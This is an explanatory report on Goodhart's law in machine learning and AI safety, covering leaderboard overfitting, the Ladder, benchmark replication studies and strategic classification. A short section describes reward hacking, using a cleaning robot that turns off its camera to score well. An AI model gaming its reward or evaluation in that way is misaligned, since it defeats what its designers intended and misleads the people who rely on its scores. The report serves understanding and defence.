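# Goodhart's law in mainstream machine learning and AI ethics, and how it compares with its use in AI safety

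## Goodhart's law and the two research communities that took it up

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. A school that judges its teachers by exam results will usually get better exam results, but over time those results will become a worse measure of how much the pupils have learned. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote the first version in 1975 about the money supply. Writers on education, medicine and public administration later adopted it, as did two groups of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers.

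One group works in AI ethics and in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Its members object to the way their own field and the technology industry treat measures as targets. This report calls their work the metric critique. The other group works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, and on the catastrophes that might follow from failure. In their work, the safety literature, they use Goodhart's law to reason about what a very powerful optimizer would do with a flawed objective. Both groups talk about proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for what one cares about but cannot measure directly, as exam results stand in for learning.

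### Three versions of the law

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. The Bank wanted to know whether it could predict the demand for money, meaning how much money people would choose to hold, from national income and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the Bank's 1970 estimates showed a quite stable relationship. The Bank used this result as one argument for scrapping its direct limits on bank lending. If the demand for money responded to interest rates in a known way, changing interest rates should be enough to control the amount of money. The authorities dropped the limits in 1971. Over the next two years, bank lending and broad money (a wide measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than the estimates implied, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of its discovery.

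Goodhart put much of the blame on the change of rules itself. Once the limits were gone, banks competed for deposits by paying much higher interest, and some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Critics had a simpler explanation, that monetary policy was too lax, and the British episode alone isn't enough to decide between the two. But Goodhart also noticed a pattern across countries. The money equations became unreliable in most developed economies between 1972 and 1974, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the equation for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen, kept working.

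Goodhart turned that observation into what he later called a jocular footnote in his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984), written for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies the paper as the first reference to the law. Most of the paper is a sober account of a new system whose operation had been "troublesome and at times unhappy". In its usual wording, the law is that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

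The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social indicators such as crime rates and test scores, and David Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks Campbell probably reached it first. Campbell wrote that the more a society relies on such a number for its decisions, the more subject the number becomes to "corruption pressures" and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a remedial teaching scheme in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, which paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to specific questions on the final test. Campbell accepted the use of achievement tests under ordinary teaching, but argued that when scores became the goal of teaching, they stopped being informative and damaged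 the teaching as well.

Most people know the law in a third version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the spread of auditing through British universities. Hood and Piotrowska point out in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had put it in much the same way a year earlier.

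These are three different claims. Goodhart's concerns a statistical relationship that stops holding when a government relies on it, which can happen without anyone cheating. Hood and Piotrowska note that the word "gaming" does not appear in the original formulation. Campbell's concerns people under pressure, and it covers harm to the activity as well as to the measure. Strathern's is the broadest. It drops Goodhart's "tend to" and makes no reference to statistics, corruption or a mechanism. This makes it easy to apply to almost anything, including a ranking of AI models, but it does not help predict how badly or how soon a particular measure will fail.

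### Why machine learning is vulnerable

A spam filter's designers want people to see only the mail they care about. A computer can't work on that wish directly, so the designers collect emails that people have marked as spam or not spam and write down an objective function, a formula that turns the program's behaviour into a single number. Here the number might be the share of those emails that the program gets wrong. Training adjusts the program's internal settings, often millions of them, to lower that number. The emails used for these adjustments are called the training set.

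A program could do well on the training set just by memorizing it. To guard against this, designers keep back a second batch of emails, the test set or holdout, and use it only to estimate how the filter will do on new mail. Often many teams want to compare their programs on equal terms, and then they agree on a benchmark: a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A public ranking of the results is a leaderboard. (Some leaderboards rank models by users' votes instead.)

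Machine learning textbooks usually define a program as learning if its performance at some task, according to a chosen measure, improves with experience. The measure is therefore part of what the field means by learning. Machine learning researchers can't do without an objective function or something very like it, whereas many central banks have run monetary policy without a target for the money supply.

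Optimization also happens at several levels. The training procedure optimizes the objective function, researchers choose among designs by test score, and other people use the leaderboard to decide which paper to read or which product to buy. At each level, people rely on a regularity that held before the optimization began, for example that email filters which score well on the test set also work well in people's inboxes. The test set is the field's own defence against Goodhart's law, and a good one, because nobody is optimizing for the score on it, but a leaderboard gives people a reason to start doing so.

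### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A measure can fail in several quite different ways. The most widely used classification of these failures comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which expands Scott Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy that is caused by optimization. They call the person who picks the proxy and acts on it the regulator.

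Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant. An imperfect proxy reflects both the goal and noise, so selecting for a high score selects for both. Height helps in basketball, but according to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse.

This case is simple enough to work by hand. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measured score $M$ as the goal $G$ plus normally distributed noise. Suppose that true quality and noise are independent, that both follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and that the noise averages zero. A candidate scores 4 points above the mean. Those 4 points are the sum of quality and luck, and because the two have the same spread there is no reason to credit one more than the other. The expected quality is therefore 2 points above the mean, and the other 2 points are luck.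 The general rule, with $\mu$ for the mean, is

$$E[G \mid M] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_N^2}\,(M - \mu)$$

where $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance of quality and $\sigma_N^2$ the variance of the noise. With equal variances the fraction is one half. If the noise had only a quarter of the variance of quality, the fraction would be 0.8 and the same candidate would have an expected quality of 3.2.

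Stricter selection makes the disappointment larger. A score of 2 implies an expected quality of 1, and a score of 6 implies 3, so the shortfall grows from 1 point to 3. The chance that the candidate who scored 4 really is at least 4 points better than average is about 1 in 430. Still, expected quality keeps rising with the score, and someone who knows only the scores can do no better than pick the top scorer. But the correlation between score and quality weakens, from 0.71 across all candidates to 0.32 among those who score more than two standard deviations above the mean, roughly the top 2 per cent.

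*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, has a section arguing that this isn't Goodhart's law at all. There is a good case for that view, since nobody in the calculation reacts to the measure and the link between score and quality in the whole pool of candidates stays the same, whereas Goodhart's money equation stopped working. But the fall from 0.71 to 0.32 fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because selection causes it. They also regard this variant as the most fundamental, because it affects every inexact metric.

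In extremal Goodhart, the rule that connects proxy and goal fails at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, so the usual relationship between height and basketball ability did not apply to him. One cause of extremal failure is a model that is too simple. Suppose the true benefit of a dose $x$ of some drug is $x - x^2/100$, and doctors have only tried doses up to 5. Within that range, the rule "benefit equals dose" is wrong by at most 0.25, which is too small to notice. At a dose of 100, the rule predicts a benefit of 100, but the true benefit is zero. The other cause is a real change of regime, as with Wadlow, where even a perfect model of ordinary people would not have helped.

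Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A teacher who wants pupils to learn more, but changes their recorded grades, raises the proxy without increasing learning. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this requires no uncertainty or mistaken belief about how the world was before the action. The teacher may understand perfectly well how learning leads to grades. Coaching in exam technique is a subtler form. It raises scores on two different tests at once, and it also removes part of the reason a pupil's score on one used to predict the score on the other.

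Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. The stock example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward (the story may well be a legend, and Manheim and Garrabrant treat it as one). The incentive creates the problem in that case, but they also describe a version without any incentive. In this version, the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus some irrelevant quantity. An agent who knows this can make the irrelevant quantity large where the agent's own goal does well, so when the regulator later selects for high scores, it also selects for the agent's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this second version the closest to Campbell's law, although the contractors in Texarkana, who earned more for higher scores, seem closer to the cobra breeders.

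Real cases often fit more than one category. The British money equation failed partly because the authorities changed the rules (a causal failure) and partly because banks and borrowers pursued their own profit under the new rules (an adversarial one). Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed, so the categories are better read as a list of mechanisms than as an interpretation of the 1975 footnote.

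### How the law reached AI research

AI safety researchers described the problem before they settled on a vocabulary for it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, included reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its reward or grading rule in a way that its designers did not intend. A standard example is a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and therefore switches off its camera. This can happen without malice or misunderstanding on the robot's part, because the reward is only a proxy for a clean room.

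Garrabrant's taxonomy followed at the end of 2017. Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, and MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced the longer treatment with Manheim the following March. Garrabrant and Manheim singled out AI because the size of a Goodhart effect depends on how strongly the proxy is optimized, and AI can optimize very strongly. The regressional calculation isn't enough to support this argument, because in it more selection still produces more quality, at least when the errors are normal rather than heavy-tailed. Strong optimization does actual harm only when one of the other mechanisms is also at work, so safety researchers have most to fear from proxies that work well in ordinary conditions and fail at extremes, or from systems that act on the measurement itself.

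The researchers behind the metric critique had more immediate complaints and mostly did not refer to the safety literature. Some ran or studied public competitions and wanted to know whether a test set still measured anything after thousands of entrants had used it. Others looked at people who change their behaviour because a model is scoring them, such as loan applicants. Further complaints concerned platforms that choose what to show by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time and shares. In nearly all of these cases the relevant optimizer is a person, a research field or a firm, and the software may be quite weak.

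Two of these critics, the data scientists Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky, called reliance on metrics a "fundamental challenge for AI". Manheim's 2023 article includes the phrase next to a reference to the taxonomy from the safety side, so at least one author was reading both literatures. LSE's list of Goodhart's own publications includes *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, a 2023 paper with Christopher Hennessy in the *International Economic Review*.

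## Leaderboard overfitting as a statistical problem, 2005 to 2019

The most mathematical part of the metric critique concerns reused test sets. Each time a team changes its program in response to its score, the next version incorporates a little information about the hidden answers. After enough rounds, the score can rise while the program gets no better at new cases. Machine learning researchers call this adaptive overfitting. In 2015, two theorists showed that in the worst case it could make random guessing look like skill. In 2019, two large studies of real benchmarks found surprisingly little of it.

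### Why a test set works once

A spam filter might be tested on 10,000 emails that its designers have had no contact with. The emails are a random sample, like the people in an opinion poll, so the filter's score will usually be within one percentage point of its accuracy on all mail of the same kind.

Scoring many filters on the same emails adds less error than one might expect, as long as the designers finished all of them before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound for this situation. With $k$ models and $n$ test cases, the chance that even one of the scores is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

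$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

For 400 models and 10,000 cases, the chance that any score is wrong by more than 2.5 points is below 0.3 per cent. Even with a million models, the chance that any score is wrong by more than 3 points is only about 3 per cent. The largest likely error grows with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, where $k$ is the number of models and $n$ the number of cases, so it rises very slowly as models are added.

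All of this requires the models to be independent of the test set. Once a designer uses one score to decide what to try next, the next model depends on which 10,000 emails happened to be in the test set. The bound then no longer applies, even if nobody cheated or looked at the emails.

*Datasets*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), traces awareness of the problem to Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook on pattern recognition, which called it "training on the testing data". A standard modern textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over. Hardly anyone follows this advice. According to Barocas and colleagues, popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

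### Early complaints and the Baidu case

In 2005 the machine learning researcher John Langford published a blog post, *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, listing eleven ways to make a system look better than it is. In one, researchers choose a program's settings by its test score. In another, a field keeps designing algorithms around datasets it has known for a decade. In a third, "overfitting by review", ten people submit papers to a conference and the reviewers accept the one with the best result, so the published number is too good even though nobody has done anything wrong. Langford had seen all eleven in use and admitted to using two himself. The first commenter had twice tried to report performance realistically, and both papers were rejected for reasons such as "disappointing results".

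*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) reported that overfitting in the choice of settings often distorted results by about as much as the differences between the algorithms being compared.

Langford suggested, as one remedy, keeping the test examples private, which he thought would slow overfitting without stopping it. The organizers of the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognizing photographs, similarly kept the test answers on a server and limited entrants to two submissions a week. In May 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu reported a top-5 error rate of 4.58 per cent, ahead of Google's 4.8 and Microsoft's 4.94. This measure counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the system's five guesses. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) presented Baidu's result as the best to date and better than human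 performance.

In a public statement, the organizers reported that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, including more than 40 in five days in March (ImageNet, 2015). They explained that extra submissions let a team enter many nearly identical systems and keep whichever scores best by chance, and also let it choose its research direction by what works on the test data. They asked Baidu to stay out of the challenge for twelve months.

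Baidu dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who denied cheating. In AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), Wu argued that the limit applied to each person, so a paper with five authors allowed around 260 submissions. This defence is weak because it doesn't explain why five authors needed 30 accounts. Wu also conceded that the team twice made more than ten submissions in a week, which breaks the rule even on his reading.

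The benefit of the extra submissions can only be estimated roughly. On a test set of 100,000 images, an error rate of this size varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. If the team had submitted 200 equally good systems with independent chance errors, the best score would on average have been about 0.18 points better than the systems' true error rate. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points. Similar systems make similar mistakes, so picking the best score probably gained Baidu less than 0.18 points, although using test scores to choose methods could have added to the gain.

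The Conversation's *AI ‘cheating’ scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* argued that the press had exaggerated the affair, since Baidu had only scaled up existing methods and other researchers caught the problem within three weeks. That seems a fair view of the science, but the organizers' two worries also apply, in a milder form, to teams that obey the rule, because two submissions a week add up to about a hundred a year.

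### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Blum and Hardt asked how badly entrants could overfit the leaderboard on a site like Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants upload predicted labels and see their score on one part of the test set, which determines their place on the public leaderboard. Kaggle holds back the rest of the test set until the competition ends, then uses it to determine the winner. Blum and Hardt described a "boosting attack" that raises an entrant's public ranking without using a model.

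Suppose the public part has 10,000 emails, each either spam or not spam. The attacker labels all of them at random by coin toss, repeats this to make 400 lists of labels, and submits every list. If a list scores below 50 per cent, the attacker inverts it by swapping "spam" and "not spam", so a score of 49.3 per cent becomes 50.7. The attacker then builds a final list by taking a majority vote of the 400 lists on each email.

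A random list gets 5,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = 50$ labels, or half a percentage point. A bell-shaped quantity is on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean, which here is about 0.4 percentage points. After the inversions every list is at least half right, so the average score is about 50.4 per cent.

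On any single email, each of the 400 lists votes correctly with a probability of about 0.504, so the expected number of correct votes is 201.6, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 \times \tfrac14} = 10$. The majority is right when more than 200 votes are correct (a coin toss can settle ties), and 200 is 1.6 votes, or 0.16 standard deviations, below the expected number. The number of correct votes roughly follows a bell curve, so it exceeds 200 about 56.3 per cent of the time, and the final list will score about 56 per cent on the leaderboard. On fresh emails it scores 50 per cent, because its labels for them are still coin tosses.

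As long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$, the same steps give a general rule:

$$\text{leaderboard accuracy} \approx \frac12 + \frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

The fake improvement in the example is more than 6 points, whereas 400 models fixed in advance would almost never have produced an error above 2.5 points. The fake improvement also grows with the square root of the number of submissions, rather than with the square root of that number's logarithm.

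Blum and Hardt's version of the attack discards the below-average lists. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, inverted them instead, which makes use of every submission, and ran the attack on 1,000 labels. The score rose from 50 to 80 per cent within 1,000 submissions. The formula is too crude when $k$ equals $n$, but the full calculation gives 79 per cent. Rounding the scores does little to prevent the attack. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, and the attack still works when the errors in the displayed scores are as large as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one percentage point for 10,000 labels.

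An honest team that keeps the changes that raised its score, drops the ones that lowered it and then averages the remaining models is following much the same procedure as an entrant who submits random guesses and combines the ones that scored well.

### The Ladder and its successors

Blum and Hardt's remedy was to tell entrants less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps a record of the best error rate so far and needs one setting, a margin $\eta$:

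1. Before the first submission, set the record to infinity.
2. When a submission arrives, compute its error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If that error rate is below the record by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and make it the new record.
4. Otherwise, leave the record as it is.
5. Show the record to the entrant and wait for the next submission.

With a margin of 0.01, a first submission with an error rate of 0.312 gets a displayed score of 0.31. A second submission with an error rate of 0.304 doesn't change the displayed score, because it isn't below 0.30. A third, with an error rate of 0.296, lowers it to 0.30. The entrant never learns that the second submission was slightly better than the first, and the boosting attack uses this kind of information.

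The proof that this works relies on counting. The record can fall only about $1/\eta$ times, and every other submission gets a reply the entrant has already seen. Anyone who knows when the record fell, and to what values, can reconstruct everything the entrant learned. That leaves a limited number of possible histories, so Blum and Hardt could list every model that might appear in any of them and apply the bound for models fixed in advance. A smaller margin allows more histories and so more overfitting, while a larger one hides real progress. With the best compromise, the error of the displayed record is, up to a constant factor, at most

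$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The guarantee now depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. In exchange, it covers only the best result so far, not the score of every submission. Other theorists had already shown, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that no efficient method can accurately score many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen models.

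The guarantee also requires many labels. By Zheng's rule of thumb, a leaderboard needs about 1,000 labels to be accurate to 0.1 and about a million to be accurate to 0.01. By the same rule, separating two systems as close as Baidu's and Google's would take more than a hundred million. Zheng also pointed out that an entrant who opens a new account for every submission faces an ordinary leaderboard, without the guarantee, because each account starts with an empty record. Blum and Hardt had foreseen this and suggested keeping one record for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

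They also designed a practical version that sets its own margin using a statistical significance test. When they ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings nearly matched Kaggle's. This showed that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but also that this contest had very little overfitting to remove. Zheng then found an attack on the self-adjusting version that starts with a list of half ones and half zeros and swaps one pair at a time.

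A more serious weakness appeared with small samples. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) studied biomedical contests, where data from a clinical trial may cover only a few hundred patients. They simulated 120 cases with 1,000 measurements each and shuffled the outcomes, so that no measurement had any real connection with them. The leaderboard used about 40 of the cases to calculate error. An attacker submits 1,000 simple models, one for each measurement, and keeps the measurement whose model caused the last drop in the displayed error. The attacker then tries adding each of the remaining 999 to the model, selects one in the same way, and repeats the process.

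After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the error on the Ladder's leaderboard had fallen to about 0.4, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1, but the expected error on new cases was still about 1. Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees very little for 40 cases, so this result doesn't contradict it. The result does mean that the Ladder protects least where data are scarce and a wasted test set is hardest to replace. The attack also needs unlimited submissions, so the older weekly limit would stop it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed blurring the displayed score by averaging it over random resamplings of the test cases.

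*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gave a firmer theoretical basis for adding noise to leaderboards. Its method, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise both when it compares a submission with the best score so far and to the score it displays. This reduces the error from roughly $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$, where $n$ is the size of the test set. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error for a test set of 10,000 falls from 4.6 percentage points to 2.5, compared with 1 point for models fixed in advance. Hardt also proved that no method can do better than about $n^{-1/3}$ if the scores it shows stay close to the real ones, so improving on that rate requires some distortion of the scores.

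The proof led to a new attack on the original Ladder. An entrant who is almost certain of some labels can use them to shift the total score of each submission, so that random guesses on the other labels keep producing feedback. In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ mostly neutralized the attack. With 10,000 labels, this is 3 percentage points, far more than the gap between the leaders of a typical contest.

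### New test sets for old benchmarks

By the late 2010s, researchers had been competing on the same few image benchmarks for almost ten years, and the theory suggested that some of their progress might not be real. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two of the benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They had started with the smaller one, CIFAR-10, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, was a good candidate because its creators had documented their procedure well and because it was widely used, ranking as the second most common dataset at a leading machine learning conference in 2017.

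Recht and colleagues copied the original procedures as closely as they could. They drew new CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection as the originals, and two graduate students did the work of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they took pictures from a similar period on the photo-sharing site Flickr, as the original had, and hired online workers to do the same labelling task. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested published models from a decade of research on these images.

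| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Rank, original to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model (PyramidNet with AutoAugment) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 to 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 to 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 to 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 to 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 to 21 |
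| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 to 64 |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues explained the drop differently from the critics, whose prediction it seemed to fit. They split it into three parts: the effect of adapting to the old test set, the effect of the new images being harder, and chance, which can account for only about a point.

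To separate the other two, they compared models of different ages. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if tuning explained the drop, later models should lose the most. Plotted against the old scores, the new scores would level off. They did nothing of the kind. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy closely followed a straight line,

$$\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$$

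so a rise from 90 to 95 per cent on the old test set went with a rise from about 79 to 88 on the new one. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11.

The slopes are less impressive than they look. Accuracy can't go above 100 per cent, so on any harder test set the gap between old and new accuracy has to narrow as models approach that ceiling. Measured by error rate, the best CIFAR-10 model made almost three times as many mistakes on the new images as on the old ones (4.5 per cent against 1.6), while the old random-features method made less than twice as many. The stronger evidence against adaptive overfitting is that the models' ranking hardly changed and that progress on the old images kept carrying over to the new ones.

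That leaves harder images as the main explanation. Recht and colleagues supported it by showing that they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly if they kept only the easiest of their candidate images. Small decisions about which images to discard changed accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Barocas and colleagues conclude that a claim such as "the state of the art is 95 per cent" has no scientific meaning on its own, while the relative performance of models seems to transfer almost perfectly. Hardt later argued more generally that benchmarks provide rankings of models rather than meaningful absolute scores.

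### 120 Kaggle competitions

Two image benchmarks are a small sample, and rebuilding a test set is slow. Kaggle competitions make the comparison easier because every submission has a public score and a private score that the entrant cannot see until the end. The same random split produced both test sets, so, unlike with the rebuilt ImageNet, one should not be harder than the other. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across 120 popular classification competitions. Hardt, who had helped invent the boosting attack, was a co-author.

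They looked most closely at 34 competitions that used plain accuracy as the score. In 33 of them, public and private scores rose together and were nearly equal. The exception was a contest on robot surface detection, whose organizers confirmed that they had not properly randomized the data split. Results were slightly less consistent among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In one of the four largest contests, the leaders' private scores were about a point lower than their public ones, and in another they were about a point higher.

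A stricter statistical test did find that in three of the four largest competitions, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than a random split would produce. The gaps stood out most among the top submissions and least among each team's first attempt, as one would expect from adaptive overfitting. But with nearly 200,000 test cases, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, and the test treats submissions as independent when many teams probably used the same software libraries. Teams probably did adapt somewhat to the public scores, but the effect was rarely larger than a percentage point.

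### Why the worst case did not happen

Large test sets are only part of the explanation. The biggest of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test cases. If it had two possible labels and a single attacker had made all those submissions, the boosting attack would have gained about 12 points. The entrants must have behaved very differently from the attacker.

One difference is that the entrants had training data and real ideas. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that genuine progress was easier to make in these contests than substantial overfitting. Entrants' models also resemble each other. Blum and Hardt noticed that the best submissions in the photo contest failed on roughly the same cases, and a thousand models that share their mistakes provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a high score by luck.

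Barocas and colleagues suggest another reason, which they call the leaderboard principle. Researchers mostly publish a model only if it clearly beats the best earlier result, so the rest of the field learns about large improvements but not small ones. This is roughly how the Ladder works, except that researchers apply the margin out of habit. If Barocas and colleagues are right, the publication bias that Langford had listed as a source of overfitting also limits it. They offer this as one of many possible explanations, and neither of the 2019 studies tested it.

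Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional calculation, which treats a high score as partly luck, also helps to explain why the rankings were stable. Chance moves a typical CIFAR-10 score by about a quarter of a percentage point, while the models Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 83 to 98 per cent. If true quality had a standard deviation of only 3 points, more than 99 per cent of any model's lead over the average would be real. The order is less reliable among the leaders, whose scores are much closer together. On the new ImageNet images, the model that had been fourth came first.

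Kaggle's rules may have helped as well. The private scores decide who wins the money, so an entrant gains little by overfitting the public leaderboard. A company that wants publicity has the opposite incentive, as the Baidu case showed. Neither study looked at deliberate attacks. Roelofs and colleagues also set aside two contests with large gaps among the top entries as outliers. One had a public test set of only 90 cases, and the other had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of typical practice, but Chaibub Neto and colleagues had found that the Ladder gave no protection with small samples, so the reassuring results don't extend to small benchmarks.

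It also does not extend to models whose training data include the test answers, a problem that became common with language models. Both studies compared a test set with a very similar one, so they could not show whether either was a good proxy for anything outside the contest. For example, more than 100 of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet challenge are dog breeds, so a model that is unusually good with dogs would do well on both the old and the new images.

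## People who adapt to being scored: strategic classification and performative prediction, 2016 to 2021

A loan applicant who knows what raises their score may change their behavior to raise it, whereas a photograph of a dog stays the same whichever model labels it. In the mid-2010s, machine learning theorists began to treat such adaptation as a mathematical problem in its own right.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; appeared at a conference in 2016) starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. A school could use the number of books to decide whom to admit, but parents who found out could fill an attic with cheap books they never read. Hardt and colleagues identified this as a case of Goodhart's law. Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret to prevent such gaming, but rules leak, and outsiders can work them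 out from the decisions. Hardt and colleagues wanted rules that would still work once they were public.

### A game between a lender and its applicants

Strategic classification is a game with two moves. The decision maker goes first and publishes a rule. Each person then sees the rule and may change their features, meaning the facts about them that the rule takes as input. Changes have a cost, which both sides know, and people make them only if acceptance is worth more to them than the cost. The decision maker applies the rule to the changed features, but the right answer still depends on what the person was like before. If $x$ stands for someone's original features, $\Delta(x)$ for their features after the change, $f$ for the published rule and $h$ for the correct decision, the decision maker tries to maximize

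$$\Pr[\,h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\,]$$

Suppose that applicants who start with a credit score of 600 or more will repay a loan and those who start lower will not. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming better borrowers, perhaps by opening extra credit accounts. Each point costs them a fiftieth of what the loan is worth to them, so nobody will add more than 50. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 600, everyone who starts at 550 or above gets a loan, and the lender loses money on those who started below 600.

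A lender who anticipates this publishes a cutoff of 650 instead. Applicants who start below 600 would have to spend more than the loan is worth to them to reach it, while those who start above 600 would spend less, so the lender accepts the right people again. But a sound applicant with a score of 620, who would have qualified under the old cutoff without spending anything, now has to gain 30 points. This costs 60 per cent of the loan's value to the applicant and gives the lender no new information.

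Hardt and colleagues proved that a decision maker can learn a nearly optimal rule of this kind from examples if the costs are "separable". Roughly, this means that each state has its own cost and moving to another state costs the difference, as when a household with 50 books buys 50 more. For arbitrary costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extended this to rules that are only locally optimal, which no efficient algorithm can find unless two complexity classes, P and PLS, are equal.

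### Who pays for the higher cutoff

The formula above counts only the lender's mistakes. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, added a measure of what the rule costs everyone else. Their "social burden" is the average amount that people who deserve acceptance would have to spend to get it:

$$\text{burden}(f) = E\left[\min_{x' :\, f(x') = \text{accept}} c(x, x') \;\middle|\; \text{the person deserves acceptance}\right]$$

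Here $c(x, x')$ is the cost of moving from features $x$ to features $x'$. If the sound applicants in the lending example have scores spread evenly from 600 to 700, a cutoff of 600 imposes no burden. A cutoff of 650 requires half of them to raise their scores by an average of 25 points. The average across all sound applicants is 12.5 points, which costs a quarter of the loan's value.

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general, provided that it is harder to look like a better prospect. Any rule that is more accurate than one that ignores gaming also imposes a larger burden. Earlier research had mostly considered the two extremes, here cutoffs of 600 and 650, but a lender could also choose 625. Compared with 600, a cutoff of 625 would halve the range of unsound applicants who get loans, and it would impose a quarter of the burden that 650 does.

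The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose one group of applicants has to pay twice as much for each point. At a cutoff of 650, its burden is half the loan's value instead of a quarter, and the sound applicant at 620 gives up because 30 points now cost more than the loan is worth. Milli and colleagues proved that the gap in burden between the groups never shrinks as the cutoff rises, even if both groups start with identical scores. A gap can also arise when costs are equal but the sound members of one group start with lower scores. In 301,536 American credit scores, they found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They assumed the cost of raising a score rather than measuring it, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

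At the same conference, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) presented *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, which examined the mistakes that remain when a decision maker must use one rule for both groups. With a cutoff of 640, the lender in the example would accept unsound applicants who started at 590 or above from the group that can raise its scores more easily, and reject sound applicants who started below 615 from the other group. Hu and colleagues proved that such mistakes always favour the group that can raise its scores more easily.

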